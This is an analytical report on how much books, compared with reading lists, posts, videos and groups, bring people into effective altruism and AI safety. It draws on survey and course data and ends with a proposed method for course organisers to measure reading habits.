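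Suppose two respondents rate three items. One gives Bostrom's works 10 points, 80,000 Hours 3 and a student group 1. The other gives them 1, 10 and 3. Bostrom's works then get 11 of the 28 points, or 39%. If the second respondent has three times the weight of the first, Bostrom's works get 13 of 56, or 23%. The weights, which were guesses, can therefore matter as much as the ratings. People who had done this kind of work for longer tended to get higher weights, which favours whatever they had read years earlier.

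Written works got about 20 to 30% of the credit among the listed items, organisations got 60 to 70%, and discussion groups and forums got 10 to 20%. The written works included blog posts and articles as well as books, and the foundation didn't publish a separate figure for books.

The share fell further when Open Philanthropy also counted direct contact with particular people. Using only the first measure, written works got about 15% of the credit, compared with 30% for those people and 40% for organisations. That 15% is a share of only the 38% of the 867 entries that named a particular person or something on the list. The rest were things like "my mom" or a generally altruistic outlook. Listed written works therefore made up a little under 6% of all entries, or about 50. The true number for written works is somewhat higher, because a book that wasn't on the list of 34 would have been counted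 among the other entries.

### Bostrom and Wait But Why

Bostrom's works introduced few people, but they were among the seven influences that Rose found to be strong on several measures. The others included Singer's and Yudkowsky's works, 80,000 Hours, and local and university groups. So one person's writing could matter as much to these respondents as a whole organisation.

People probably read Bostrom after something else had made them curious, which would make his work an involvement factor but not a first exposure. The foundation reported Bostrom's works as a single item, so we can't tell how much of their influence came from *Superintelligence* and how much from his papers.

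The blog Wait But Why shows the opposite pattern. About half as many people credited it with introducing them to the ideas as credited Giving What We Can, an organisation whose members pledge part of their income to charity. Open Philanthropy found this surprisingly good for one blog, which had a post on superintelligent AI and another on careers. Yet only a few respondents said in the brainstorm that Wait But Why had been important to them. It was also missing from the list of 34, so the list could not remind anyone of it.

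The AI post on Wait But Why drew on the work of Bostrom and the futurist Ray Kurzweil. Some readers must have learned Bostrom's argument from the post and credited the blog.

### How much the question changes the answer

Some respondents contradicted themselves within a single questionnaire. Of the 50 that Open Philanthropy looked at closely, about one in five named an organisation, work or group among their four most important factors, but later, when choosing from the list, ranked something above it that they had left out of the four. People whose answers change within a few hours can't be very precise about how a book influenced them six years earlier.

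The list seems to have caused some of this. Open Philanthropy, which was on its own list, came first or second on the measures that used the list but thirteenth or fifteenth on those that didn't. It advised readers mostly to ignore its own score, since the survey wasn't anonymous and it funded many of the other items. Local groups showed the opposite pattern, ranking first or joint first without the list and fourth or seventh with it.

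People who see a name on a list may say whether they like it instead of whether it helped them. A well-known book could easily benefit, because respondents may admire it even if they wouldn't have remembered to mention it without the list. But a list can also remind people of something that did matter. The foundation couldn't tell which effect was stronger and recommended giving all four measures about equal weight. Anyone who quotes only one measure should say whether respondents saw a list.

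### The EA Survey

The EA Survey, which the research organisation Rethink Priorities now runs, is open to anyone in the movement and gets thousands of responses. Respondents give one answer for where they first heard of effective altruism, and can choose several factors that were important for getting involved. In Sleegers and Moss's *EA Survey 2022*, 13.1% of respondents had first heard of it through a book, article or blog post. In the 2024 round the share was 12.7%, behind personal contact and 80,000 Hours.

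That answer combines a 300-page book with a newspaper article. In 2024, 220 people who chose it gave further details, and 111 of them mentioned a book, 65 an article and 24 a blog. If none of the other 20 meant a book, the share of all respondents who first heard through one is

12.7% × 111 ÷ 220 = 6.4%

If the 20 split the same way as everyone else, the divisor becomes 200 and the share 7.0%. Both results assume that people who gave no details were like those who did. Someone who remembers a title may be more likely to fill in the box than someone who vaguely remembers an article, which would make 6 to 7% too high. But some people who chose LessWrong explained that they had come through *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a long piece of fan fiction by Yudkowsky, so the figure leaves out some readers of book-length works.

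Most of the 111 people named books on charity and ethics by two philosophers. William MacAskill's *Doing Good Better* got about 33 mentions, and Singer's books got about 43, counting people who named him without giving a title. Yudkowsky's fan fiction came next with five. No book on AI safety made the list of the most common titles, so probably none got more than about five mentions.

Books do much better as a factor in getting people involved. The table compares the 2024 answers to both questions. "Highly engaged" means people who placed themselves in the top two of five levels of engagement with effective altruism, and "less engaged" means everyone else.

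| Source | First heard there, all respondents | Important for involvement, highly engaged | Important for involvement, less engaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal contact | 17.9% | 60.9% | 26.5% |
| 80,000 Hours | 15.8% | 62.1% | 55.8% |
| Local or university group | about 8% | 40.5% | 19.0% |
| Book | 6 to 7% (derived) | 36.1% | 18.3% |

The share of highly engaged people who called a book important is at least five times the share of all respondents who first heard of effective altruism through one. Part of that gap exists because people could choose only one first source but several important factors, and they chose 3.7 factors on average. Even so, most people who credited a book must have first heard of effective altruism somewhere else.

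Highly engaged people were twice as likely to credit a book, but they were also about twice as likely to credit a group or a personal contact. This pattern doesn't show that books produce commitment. People who spend years in a movement come across more of what it offers, so they have more to credit. Some may well have read the book because they were already committed.

### Readers of books and members of groups

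In a reply to readers of the 2022 results, Sleegers and Moss noted that in the 2019 data, many more highly engaged people had read a book on effective altruism than had joined a local group. Yet local groups got far more credit for getting people involved.

By 2024 the gap had narrowed, with 40.5% of highly engaged people crediting groups and 36.1% crediting books. But this argument depends on how much credit each source gets from the people it reached. Suppose that 80% of highly engaged people had read a book and 60% had joined a group. Then 45% of the readers would credit a book, and 68% of the group members would credit a group. The 80% and 60% are made up, but groups would get the higher share as long as more people had read a book than joined a group.

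These answers don't justify paying for groups instead of books. A group takes up many evenings and needs an organiser, while a book may cost £10 and take a few days to read. Groups also hand out books and discuss them, so someone who read *Doing Good Better* with a student group may credit the group, the book or both. Her answer doesn't show which made more difference to her.

### Whether fewer newcomers arrive through books

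Of the people who got involved most recently, 9.15% first heard through a book, article or blog post, compared with 12.7% of all respondents in 2024. If books make up the same share of that category as before, about 5% of these recent arrivals came through a book. In the same group, 24.6% came through 80,000 Hours.

Part of this apparent decline could come from who leaves. Sleegers and Moss warn that people who joined in different years may differ because some kinds of people drop out sooner. Suppose that 9 of every 100 newcomers have always arrived through a book or article, and that they are twice as likely as the others to stay for five years. Among people who joined five years ago and stayed, 18 of every 109, or 17%, would then have arrived that way, compared with 9% of newcomers. Ruling this out would require comparing surveys that each reached people soon after they joined.

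The survey also reaches some people more easily than others. In 2024, 18.5% of respondents came to it through 80,000 Hours. When the analysts left those respondents out, the share who had first heard of the movement from 80,000 Hours fell from 15.8% to 11.5%. An organisation with a newsletter can send its followers to a survey, but a publisher cannot reach people who bought *Doing Good Better* in a shop and never joined a mailing list, so the survey probably undercounts those readers.

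The bigger problem for AI safety is that the EA Survey's questions are about how people came to effective altruism, not how they came to AI safety. Earlier analyses of the survey suggest that about 60% of members who put the long-run future first used to put another cause first. Someone who read Singer in 2012, gave to malaria charities and moved to AI safety in 2019 after talking to a colleague counts as having arrived through a book, even though a conversation brought her to AI safety. People who read *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and went straight to work on AI policy may be missing from the survey because they have never heard of it.

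### Twelve accounts of entering AI safety

Accounts from people in AI safety avoid that problem, but there are few of them. *How to become an AI safety researcher*, from about 2022, is based on interviews with eleven people. Three said *Superintelligence* was particularly important in their decision to work on AI safety, and three said the same of writing by 80,000 Hours. The table adds a twelfth account, from the blog post series *Diary of a Doomer*. The years are those given for entry or first contact, and "not given" means the account has no dates.

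| Year | Person | Early contact or interest | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | Justin Shovelain | Posts by Yudkowsky and others on a mailing list | Chose university courses to suit, then a fellowship at MIRI's predecessor |
| 2007 | Writer of *Diary of a Doomer* | A fellow student who admired Kurzweil | Took every available course related to AI |
| 2008 | Ramana Kumar | LessWrong and the Sequences | A MIRI workshop |
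| 2016 or later | Vael Gates | A research centre on human-compatible AI at Berkeley | A safety project during a doctorate |
| 2016 | Alex Turner | Yudkowsky's fan fiction | *Superintelligence* in 2017, then a change of doctoral topic |
| 2018 | John Wentworth | Already knew of AI safety from university | A series of posts close to his own research, then a MIRI fellowship |
| Not given | William Saunders | Early posts on rationality and effective altruism | A MIRI fellowship |
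| Not given | Ondrej Bajgar | Wait But Why's article on AI | Studied machine learning, and came to worry about safety later |
| Not given | Dan Hendrycks | A suggestion from an acquaintance in his first year at university | A doctorate in machine learning |
| Not given | Ethan Perez | Careers advice from 80,000 Hours | A research paper, *AI Safety via Debate* |
| Not given | Stephen | Effective altruism at school and university | *Superintelligence*, then a move out of biology |
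| Not given | Scott Emmons | An ethics course and Singer's *Practical Ethics* | *Superintelligence* and 80,000 Hours |

The three people who credited *Superintelligence* had all read or done something related beforehand. Turner had read Yudkowsky's fan fiction, Stephen had joined an effective altruism club, and Emmons had become interested in ethics through Singer. The book then helped turn their general interest into work on AI safety. This fits what Open Philanthropy found about Bostrom's works. But three people are too few to establish a pattern, and some of them may be among the people Open Philanthropy studied.

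*Superintelligence* was also the obvious book to name because, according to *How to become an AI safety researcher*, it was one of the main books on AI risk when these people were becoming interested. *How to become an AI safety researcher* suggests *Human Compatible* or *The Alignment Problem* for people starting now. Someone who entered the field in 2003 or 2008 couldn't have read any of these three books first, because none had been published. No dated entry is later than 2018, so the table can't show whether anyone now starts with a safety textbook or with Yudkowsky and Soares's bestseller.

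Hendrycks later wrote the Center for AI Safety's textbook, but he entered the field at the suggestion of someone he knew. His book didn't exist when he was a student, so his path doesn't count against it. For the same reason, researchers' memories are a poor guide to what today's newcomers would use.

### Surveys of programme alumni

Training programmes could collect much better evidence, since they keep lists of everyone they admit. But they mostly ask alumni what the programme did for them. When MATS surveyed its alumni in the third quarter of 2025, 123 responded. The benefits they reported most often were better research or technical skills (32 people), a stronger CV (30) and professional connections (24). The published results don't cover what alumni had read before applying.

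Survey results can depend heavily on who replies. In an earlier survey, from 2024, MATS got replies from 72 alumni of its first four programmes, or 46% of them, and 78% of those who replied were working on AI alignment or control. That is about 56 people out of roughly 157 alumni. Depending on what the others were doing, the share among all of them could be anywhere from 36% to 90%. Answers to a question about books would be uncertain for the same reason.

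BlueDot contacted alumni of its alignment course in January 2024 and looked them up online. It estimated that 123 of 342 were working more or less full-time on AI safety, up from 18 when the course accepted them. Looking people up helps make up for missing replies, but a LinkedIn profile doesn't show whether someone read *Human Compatible*. Published answers about early reading are also hard to find for ARENA, SPAR and AI Safety Camp (where newcomers work on research projects in teams), though the organisers may have asked.

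At least one survey included the right question, which is where people already engaged with AI safety first came across it. *Your specific attitudes towards AI safety* announced the survey. The organisers expected about 100 responses and planned to publish the results, but these are hard to find. A commenter on *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights* offered to privately share a survey of 70 people on, roughly, what had converted them, which may be the same survey. A funder about to spend tens of thousands of euros on a textbook could ask for it.

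*Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights* covers what people wanted next. In a 2021 survey by the organisation AI Safety Support, academics were much keener than people in industry on reading lists, overviews and project ideas. This shows some demand for organised reading, but not specifically for books. The person who ran the survey estimated that half of the respondents came from the audience of Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. If the survey had included a question about first exposure, many respondents would have named videos, and the result would mostly have reflected where the link had been shared.

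### Readers whom the book put off

A data scientist in Finland, who helped to organise an effective altruism group there, started *Superintelligence* in 2019 but soon gave up. She finished it on a second try in 2021. She found parts of it, including a passage about AIs built by aliens, so strange that she took the risk from AI much less seriously than before. She found *Human Compatible* far more credible. A friend who researched algorithms read both books and decided to stay out of AI safety.

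Both of them finished *Superintelligence*, so they would count as successes in any survey of completion, but the friend wouldn't appear in a survey of AI safety researchers. Rose admits that Open Philanthropy's survey has this weakness too, since it covers mainly success stories and captures little about people who started towards the field but turned away.

Because of this survivorship bias, surveys of the field can estimate what share of researchers credit a book, but not what share of readers become researchers, which is what a funder needs to know. In the interviews, three of eleven people, or 27%, credited *Superintelligence*. If the field had 300 researchers at the time and the same share credited the book, that would be about 82 people. One reader in 24 would have entered the field and credited the book if 2,000 people had read it, and one in 244 if 20,000 had, but the researchers'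 answers would be the same in both cases.

The data scientist also asked people what had convinced them. While taking the AI Safety Fundamentals course, she looked for participants who had worked in machine learning before they became interested in safety. Three people replied, and by her account all three named *Superintelligence* as a deep influence. After she published this, someone she had contacted recalled not mentioning the book. That person may have been a fourth she hadn't counted, or either of them may have misremembered the conversation. If the person was one of the three and remembered correctly, the share who named the book falls from 100% to 67%.

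Her friends in the local group gave a different answer. When she asked what they had read before they became convinced, the most common reply was that they had always thought AI was important and started reading because of that. People like this may sincerely credit a book when it mainly gave them arguments for something they already believed. Others would have been convinced by the next book or post they read. To learn how many, someone would have to ask people both before and after they read the book.

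## Whether books compete with, complement or are bypassed by reading lists and posts

People who credit a book in a survey rarely say what else they were reading at the time. Someone who names *Superintelligence* may also have read fifty posts, and the book could have replaced other posts, led them to the ones they read, or made no difference to their other reading. Newcomers would spend their time differently in each case, so looking at how they spend it gives us a rough test.

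### The hours a book takes

Books and lists should compete because newcomers have little time for either, and BlueDot Impact allows only two to three hours a week for reading. The table compares how long different readings take. It assumes a speed of 240 words a minute for a trade book and two to three minutes a page for Hendrycks's 494-page textbook. The last row comes from The Turing Prize's *Recommended Resources*, a list on AI alignment that gives a time for each item.

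| Reading | Basis | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Trade book of 60,000 words | 240 words a minute | 4 h 10 min |
| Hendrycks's textbook | 2 to 3 minutes a page | 16 to 25 h |
| Eight-week reading list | 2 to 3 hours a week | 16 to 24 h |
| First six items on The Turing Prize's list | Times printed on the list | 5 h 30 min |

The textbook takes as long as the eight-week list, so few people with jobs will read both in the same two months. A short trade book takes less time than the six items, two of which last two hours each. It would take up about two weeks of a course's reading time.

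Where books have replaced links, organisers made the choice, as with the groups in Germany and Russia that switched to the *AI Safety Atlas*. *The Precipice* makes up most of the core reading for the Cambridge Long View Initiative's introductory course on existential risk, according to *Self-study*, an online directory of courses and reading lists. Organisers also replace long works with short ones. The first week of *Technical AI Safety Reading List*, adapted from an AI Safety Fundamentals syllabus, includes a summary of Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* but not the report itself, which is about 200 pages long.

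These cases show organisers treating books and links as substitutes, but none shows a newcomer skipping links because she had opened a book. The argument that books and links compete for limited hours also fails for a trade book that someone reads before her course starts, though a textbook that takes 16 hours or more would be harder to fit in beforehand.

Books and reading lists don't compete with the weekly group. In *Is the AGI strategy course right for you?*, BlueDot Impact tells applicants that the course materials are free online and that they are applying for access to a community of more than 8,000 people. BlueDot rejects more than half of them. Rejected applicants can still read the materials, but alone, and a book might suit them better than it suits someone with a group to keep up with.

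### Books on public lists

Books and lists could also complement each other, because a book provides background in a sensible order and a list provides recent work and opposing views. 80,000 Hours' *11 essential readings on AI safety, risk, and alignment* (2025) ends with an essay by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, published only seven months earlier. Few printed books could include anything that recent. If list-makers see books as complements, their lists should include books.

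The table codes four lists. It counts a series of novels as one work.

| List | Entries | Books | Where the books appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ngo's list of 2020, as linked below | 20 | 1 trade book | Among five works to start with |
| *Self-study* | 24 | 2 textbooks, plus 2 programmes that use books | Beside courses and other lists |
| *Technical AI Safety Reading List*, week 1 | 9 | None | A summary of a long report is optional |
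| AISafety.info's book page | 15 | All 15, including 1 safety textbook | On a page of their own |

The first list, in Ngo's *EA reading list* (2020), covers existential risk and longtermism (the view that improving the far future should be a moral priority), so AI is only part of its subject. Ngo initially left out *The Precipice*, a book published that year. A reader asked about it within hours, and Ngo agreed that it belonged and added it. Of the other 19 works, one is Nick Beckstead's book-length doctoral thesis and most of the rest are papers and posts. Someone compiling such a list evidently thinks of papers and posts first, even when a new book covers the same subject.

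*Self-study* is harder to interpret. It includes the Atlas and Hendrycks's textbook, the course built on *The Precipice*, and a 20-day reading challenge that mixes books with articles. But because a directory offers alternatives, a self-learner who picks the Atlas may be choosing it over one of BlueDot's courses, in which case the two would be competing.

AISafety.info lists its books separately from its 300 or more short articles. The books include nine easy introductions, three longer works and three works of fiction. For the longest, *Rationality: From AI to Zombies*, the page highlights the two parts that deal most with AI, which makes the book more like a reading list. An older list in the Future of Life Institute's *Introductory resources on AI safety research* includes a short e-book by Stuart Armstrong among the posts and papers.

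List-makers therefore include few books, and they usually recommend the whole book. Excerpts would be the easiest way to combine books and reading lists, but they are rare on these lists. The *Technical AI Safety Reading List* assigns half of one part of *AGI Safety from First Principles*, but that is a series of online essays rather than a book.

Personal accounts are better evidence that people use both books and links. The data scientist in Finland read both, but she writes in *How I failed to form views on AI safety* that after two books and a course she still couldn't understand why other people thought AI safety was important, and decided she needed more personal conversations.

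Some organisations also publish both books and online material. 80,000 Hours' *Half-year update* (2026) announced a new edition of its career guide for late May, with Penguin Random House, including two new chapters on AI. 80,000 Hours already had a website, a podcast and a newsletter, so it must have thought bookshops would add something. It also asked its existing readers to preorder, so some buyers would have been reading its articles for years.

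### Keen people read more of everything

A survey of course participants would probably find that people who had read a book had also read more of the links. This wouldn't show that books and reading lists complement each other, because the same result could appear even if reading a book made everyone read fewer links than they otherwise would have.

Suppose 100 people take a course. Without a book, the 50 keen participants would read 40 links each and the other 50 would read 10 each. Anyone who reads the book skips five links to make time for it, and 80% of the keen participants read it, compared with 20% of the others.

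- The 50 book readers are 40 keen people who read 35 links each and 10 others who read 5 each, an average of 29.
- The 50 people who don't read the book are 10 keen people who read 40 links each and 40 others who read 10 each, an average of 16.

The book readers still read almost twice as many links as the other participants, even though each of them read five fewer because of the book, so comparing the two groups hides that reduction. The EA Survey's engagement figures have the same problem. Asking participants at the start how keen they are would help, but people who give the same answer may still differ in how much they read.

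Personal accounts have the same problem, because people who write several thousand words about how they came to AI safety are likely to be among those who read everything.

### Getting a book's argument second-hand

Some people learn a book's argument from a post or a video and never open the book. The blog Wait But Why spread Bostrom's ideas this way, and 80,000 Hours' YouTube channel, AI in Context, did something similar in March 2026 for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

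In *New Video*, Messinger and Floyd (2026) explain that their team adapted the book's central fictional scenario and set out the book's argument. The team interviewed Soares for five hours to understand his whole outlook. They also interviewed a member of Congress, a former White House AI adviser and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whose views on the book vary. The team said where they disagreed with the book too. A viewer therefore gets the story, the main argument and some objections in one sitting.

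Viewers of the video can miss parts of the argument. One who liked the production said it hadn't made clear why the AI in the story released a virus or why it acted as it did in the final extinction. Another thought the video might be too technical for a general audience. These are only two comments, both on a forum whose readers know the subject well. The book has more room to explain each step, but readers who give up early miss the later steps.

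The second-hand route makes sales a poor measure of a book's influence. If the video has a million viewers and 20,000 people buy the book, most of the people who know its argument will have got it from the video. But the book deserves only part of the credit for that audience. Messinger and Floyd had already decided to present a full case for worrying about AI, and found it convenient that the book existed. Without it, they might have made a similar video from other material.

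The video is good news for a donor who only wants the argument to spread, but a donor about to pay for a translation of the book has reason to worry that a subtitled video would reach the same people for less money. Published figures on how many viewers went on to buy or borrow the book are hard to find, so we can't tell whether the video led people to read the book or to skip it.

### Starting from video and podcasts

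Newcomers may bypass books because they already spend their time elsewhere. In *80,000 Hours is producing AI in Context*, Chana Messinger and Aric Floyd describe more than a decade of newsletters, articles and "extremely lengthy podcasts", then say that "today's world calls for video".

*Retrospective and Learnings from AI in Context's First Two Videos* (Messinger, 2025) reports that the first long video, about a scenario called *AI 2027*, had 8.9 million views, while the team had expected 15,000 to 50,000. The second, about a chatbot that called itself MechaHitler, had 2.7 million. Viewers watched the first for about 1.4 million hours in total and the second for 419,000.

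The 1.4 million hours of viewing would be enough for about 336,000 people to finish a 60,000-word book, at 4 hours 10 minutes each. But the average view lasted only about nine minutes. That can introduce someone to AI risk, while a four-hour book can also answer objections. Video and books may not compete. One person who had already read *AI 2027* found the video more moving than the text.

The view counts also include people who were not new to the subject. 80,000 Hours promoted the first video in a newsletter to 500,000 people, and many of the earliest viewers came from it. Messinger says the team has no good data on who watches or whether they do anything differently afterwards, and called this the team's biggest open question when a reader asked about it.

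ControlAI, a British non-profit, reached far more people through a YouTuber's channel than through its own. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the videos on ControlAI's channel had just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026, whereas a single paid collaboration with a YouTuber had 1.6 million. Most people who watched the collaboration were following someone they already liked. An unknown author of a trade book also lacks an existing audience, but a publisher can't pay to reach an established author's readers the way ControlAI paid to reach the YouTuber's viewers.

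Podcasts can take as long as books. In notes to a June 2026 interview, Qureshi (2026) points newcomers to AI to a "crash course" of ten 80,000 Hours podcast episodes. At two hours an episode, the course would take 20 hours, about as long as reading Hendrycks's textbook. The course shows that 80,000 Hours expects some beginners to choose audio, but 80,000 Hours published no count of how many finish it.

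BlueDot Impact also expects newcomers to have already done some reading. Its description of who the AGI Strategy course is for begins with people who have "read some essays". BlueDot recommends the course as a starting point, so the essays come before the first week of organised reading.

Chatbot use may be the most important gap in the evidence. A newcomer in 2026 can ask a chatbot to explain AI risk or summarise *Superintelligence*, then ask about whatever was unclear. Figures on how many people start this way are hard to find, and without them nobody can say what share of newcomers bypass books.

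### What a dollar buys

Chen and Abramovitch (2025), in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, compared channels using

score = viewer-minutes × Qa × Qf × Qm ÷ cost in dollars

Qa is higher for an audience that a funder especially wants to reach. Qf measures how well a video conveys its message, compared with a typical video by Robert Miles. Qm measures how closely that message matches what the funder wants to say. Good channels scored 150 to 300, equivalent to 2.5 to 5 hours of viewing by an average person per dollar.

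Chen and Abramovitch planned to cover books later, but their method can easily be applied to one. Suppose a campus group gives a newcomer a $15 trade book and she spends 250 minutes reading all of it, or about 17 minutes per dollar. To match a good channel, those minutes would need a combined weight of 9 to 18. Chen and Abramovitch gave Miles's audience a weight of 12, so a book given to a promising student could do as well as a good channel. If only one recipient in four reads the book and the others read none of it, the weight would have to be 36 to 72. The comparison also favours the book because it leaves out the cost of writing, whereas the channels' costs include production.

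The scores are very sensitive to the data. The creator of The Inside View, which publishes interviews and clips about AI safety, objected that the analysis had counted only a tenth of his TikTok viewing. Using his own viewing figures and the higher cost that Abramovitch insisted on, he calculated 160 viewer-minutes per dollar instead of 18. He also thought the assumption that people watch a third of a podcast was too generous, because viewers of his most-viewed podcasts watched an average of 12%.

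Miles's ranking depends mostly on the weights. Chen and Abramovitch estimated that his videos had cost about $1 million and drawn 31.6 million viewer-minutes, which is only 32 minutes per dollar before weighting. They gave his audience a high weight after Abramovitch asked about 50 people to name AI safety YouTubers or creators they followed. Everyone named Miles first, and three people said they worked in AI safety because of his videos, so his channel has brought some people into the field. But most of the 50 were at social gatherings in San Francisco, and the question was about video creators, so nobody had a reason to mention a book.

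Messinger's estimate is even less certain. The first video cost $0.11 per hour watched, including staff time. Messinger guesses that an hour of watching is worth between 1/3 and 1/300 of an hour spent reading the 80,000 Hours website, so the equivalent of an hour's reading costs between $0.33 and $33. A $15 book that someone reads to the end costs $3.60 an hour, so it could be anywhere from about ten times more expensive than the video to about nine times cheaper.

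*Rethinking the impact of AI safety videos* objects to counting minutes watched at all if the aim is to get people to act. The same objection applies to completion rates for books, since someone who reads only half of *The Alignment Problem* may apply to a fellowship, while someone who reads it twice may not.

### What machine-learning researchers preferred in 2022

The pilot with about 28 machine-learning researchers is the only controlled comparison of introductory readings here. In *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?*, Gates and Burns (2022) gave them all the same eight readings and talks in a fixed order. The researchers rated each from 1 to 7 on how much they liked it, how far they agreed with it and how informative it was. The table gives the combined ranking. The materials by Bowman and Russell shared a 30-minute slot.

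| Place | Material | Minutes allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Jacob Steinhardt, opening posts of *More is Different for AI* | 30 |
| 2 | Vael Gates, talk on what researchers think about future AI | 45 |
| 3 | Sam Bowman, essay for language researchers | 30, with Russell |
| 4 | John Schulman, post on common arguments | 15 |
| 5 | Stuart Russell, *Of Myths and Moonshine* | 30, with Bowman |
| 6 | Paul Christiano, talk on alignment research | 30 |
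| 7 | Ajeya Cotra, essay on why alignment could be hard | 30 |
| 8 | Joe Carlsmith, talk on power-seeking AI | 30 |

Length doesn't explain the order. The longest item came second and the shortest fourth, and the bottom three each took 30 minutes, the same as the top item. But every item took between 15 and 45 minutes, so the results don't show how researchers would react to a book of four hours or more. The whole set took three and a half hours, nearly as long as a short trade book, but the researchers were paid for their time, so the study doesn't show that they would have read that much unprompted.

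Small differences in the ranking mean little. Steinhardt's posts averaged 5.7 for liking and Gates's talk 5.4, each with a standard error of 0.2. A reader calculated that a gap at least this large would occur 29% of the time if researchers liked the two equally. His test assumed that separate groups rated the two, but the same people rated both, so comparing each person's two scores could give a different result.

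Readers can also like a text without being persuaded by it. On LessWrong, several readers pointed out that Steinhardt's posts say little about existential risk, so researchers may have preferred them because they contained less to disagree with. The researchers could see who had written each piece, and Gates agreed that a writer's standing in machine learning probably affected the ratings. A fair test of length would give researchers a chapter and a short post that make the same argument and are by the same person.

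The study is now mainly of historical interest because the researchers gave their ratings before either safety textbook was finished and before AI risk was widely covered in the news. Researchers in 2026 may react differently. Gates thought a follow-up was likely if funding allowed, but a published test that includes a book is hard to find.

### Which relation fits which newcomer

How books relate to reading lists and posts seems to vary among newcomers. In the table, "moderate" means several independent cases or counts agree, and "weak" means the support comes from a few accounts or from reasoning about time.

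| Newcomer | Relation that fits best | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Self-learner | Bypass at first, since posts and video are easier to come across; complement later, when a keen reader wants the whole argument | Moderate for the large audience of video, weak for what viewers read next |
| University student | Competition between a textbook and papers, with the instructor choosing | Moderate for what instructors assign, none for what students read when they have both |
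| Training programme participant | Competition if the book is a textbook assigned during the course; complement if it is a trade book read before or after | Moderate for organisers swapping one for the other, weak for participants |
| Researcher changing fields | Bypass, through technical pieces and conversations | Weak, because the 2022 study included no books |

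## How a programme can measure this itself

Unlike most people who survey the field, a course organiser has a list of everyone who applied. She can question newcomers before the course influences them, contact those who quit or didn't get in, and randomly choose who gets a book. All of this fits into one application cycle, except the last follow-up.

| When | Who | What the organiser does |
|---|---|---|
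| On the application form | All applicants | Asks what they have read, before selecting anyone |
| A month before the course | Accepted applicants | Offers a random half a book, or a place on a textbook track |
| Last week of the course | All applicants, including dropouts and people she rejected | Repeats the reading questions, and gives participants a test |
| A year later | All applicants | Repeats the questions and asks about current work |

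### Questions for the application form

1. Where did you first come across the idea that advanced AI could cause large-scale harm? Name the title, person or event. Then say which kind of source it was: a book, a news or magazine article, a blog or forum post, a research paper, a video, a podcast, a course, a conversation, a chatbot or something else.
2. What has been most useful to you in learning about AI safety? Name up to three things, the most useful first, and say which kind each one was.
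3. Which of these titles have you opened, in print, online or as audio?
4. How much of each did you read or listen to: less than a tenth, a tenth to a half, more than half, or all of it? If you only wanted certain chapters, did you finish those?

Questions 1 and 2 belong on a separate page, because a list of titles prompts people to credit things they wouldn't otherwise have mentioned. The list in question 3 could include the seven books that come up most in the evidence and two long online pieces, Wait But Why's article on AI and *AGI Safety from First Principles*. Without the online pieces, the list would remind people only of books. The tenth title is an invented book, such as *The Obedient Engine* by Laura Mendham. Blank lines let applicants add other books, articles and posts.

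Applicants have to state the kind of source because organisers often can't work it out later. In 2023 Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) asked people who worked on global catastrophic risks, or seemed likely to, for the four main influences on their careers. Asya's *The case for AI safety capacity building work* lists the most common answers from 329 people. Writing by six named authors got 101 mentions, 37 of them for Yudkowsky, but the list doesn't separate books from posts, so those 37 people could have meant his essays, his fan fiction or a single forum post.

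Applicants also want a place, so some will exaggerate. The organiser can reduce this by promising that nobody involved in selection will see the answers.

### Using the invented title

*The Obedient Engine* doesn't exist, so the share of applicants who say they have opened it gives a rough measure of overclaiming. In *The Over-Claiming Technique* (2003), Paulhus, Harms and colleagues asked respondents how well they knew various people, events and products, a fifth of which didn't exist. The measure remained valid even when the researchers warned respondents about the invented items or told them to fake a good result. An organiser can therefore tell applicants that one title is invented.

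Let o be the share who say they opened a real book, and c the share who claim the invented one. If people who haven't opened a book are equally likely to claim either, the true share t satisfies o = t + (1 − t)c, which gives

t = (o − c) ÷ (1 − c)

If 35% of respondents say they have opened *Superintelligence* and 5% say they have opened the invented book, about 32% actually opened *Superintelligence*. This correction is probably too small for a famous book, because people can more easily convince themselves that they once opened it.

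*Vocabulary overclaiming* warns that invented items may attract more false claims if they sound familiar. The organiser should check that no real book has a title similar to the invented one, and could show half the applicants a different invented title. If 2% claim to have read one and 9% claim to have read the other, the titles differ too much for either to be a good measure of honesty.

One invented title can't show which individuals exaggerate. According to the University of British Columbia's *The Over-Claiming Technique (OCT)*, much of the early research used 150 items and scored people's knowledge separately from how readily they claimed to know things. A course organiser can use a single invented title to adjust a total, but shouldn't reject anyone for claiming to have read it.

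### Following up the people who left

Repeating question 1 at the end of the course tests how well people remember their first source. If a quarter of them name a different one, a survey that asks researchers about events ten years ago deserves little trust. Dropouts and rejected applicants should get the same questions as everyone else, because surveys with survivorship bias leave these people out. Dropouts can also say which reading they were on when they stopped.

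Getting replies is the hard part. Whittington, Low and Allis gave away 250 copies of MacAskill's *Doing Good Better* in New Zealand, each with a sticker showing their contact details. When they wrote about it, they had 80 replies to their follow-up survey and none for the other 170 copies.

The organiser can do better by asking on the application form for permission to write to applicants again and to look up their jobs online. She can also pay for replies. The costs below assume $20 per reply.

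### Offering a random half a book

Comparing people who chose to read a book with people who didn't would mostly compare keen participants with less keen ones. Offering the book to participants chosen at random avoids this, provided the organiser compares everyone who was offered it with everyone who wasn't, whether or not they read it.

For a trade book, the organiser can pick individual participants at random and send them copies a month before the course. For a textbook, she has to assign whole discussion groups, because each group needs a shared text. The other groups should cover the same topics through links, with the same hours and equally experienced facilitators. The Center for AI Safety's nine-week course could serve as the textbook track if the organiser built a nine-week reading list to match it.

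She then compares four things:

- **Knowledge.** Participants take the same test in the last week, and both sets of readings must contain the answers.
- **Persistence.** The organiser's own attendance records show who came to the last session, so she needs no replies.
- **Other reading.** Counting the links each person opens, and the people with the offer who open the book, shows whether the book competes with the list, complements it or goes unread.
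- **Later work.** A year on, somebody who doesn't know who got the offer looks up what each person does.

The organiser should publish this plan before the course begins. There are four outcomes and several ways to measure each, so if she decides afterwards what to report, she can usually find a result that favours the book.

### Trials to learn from

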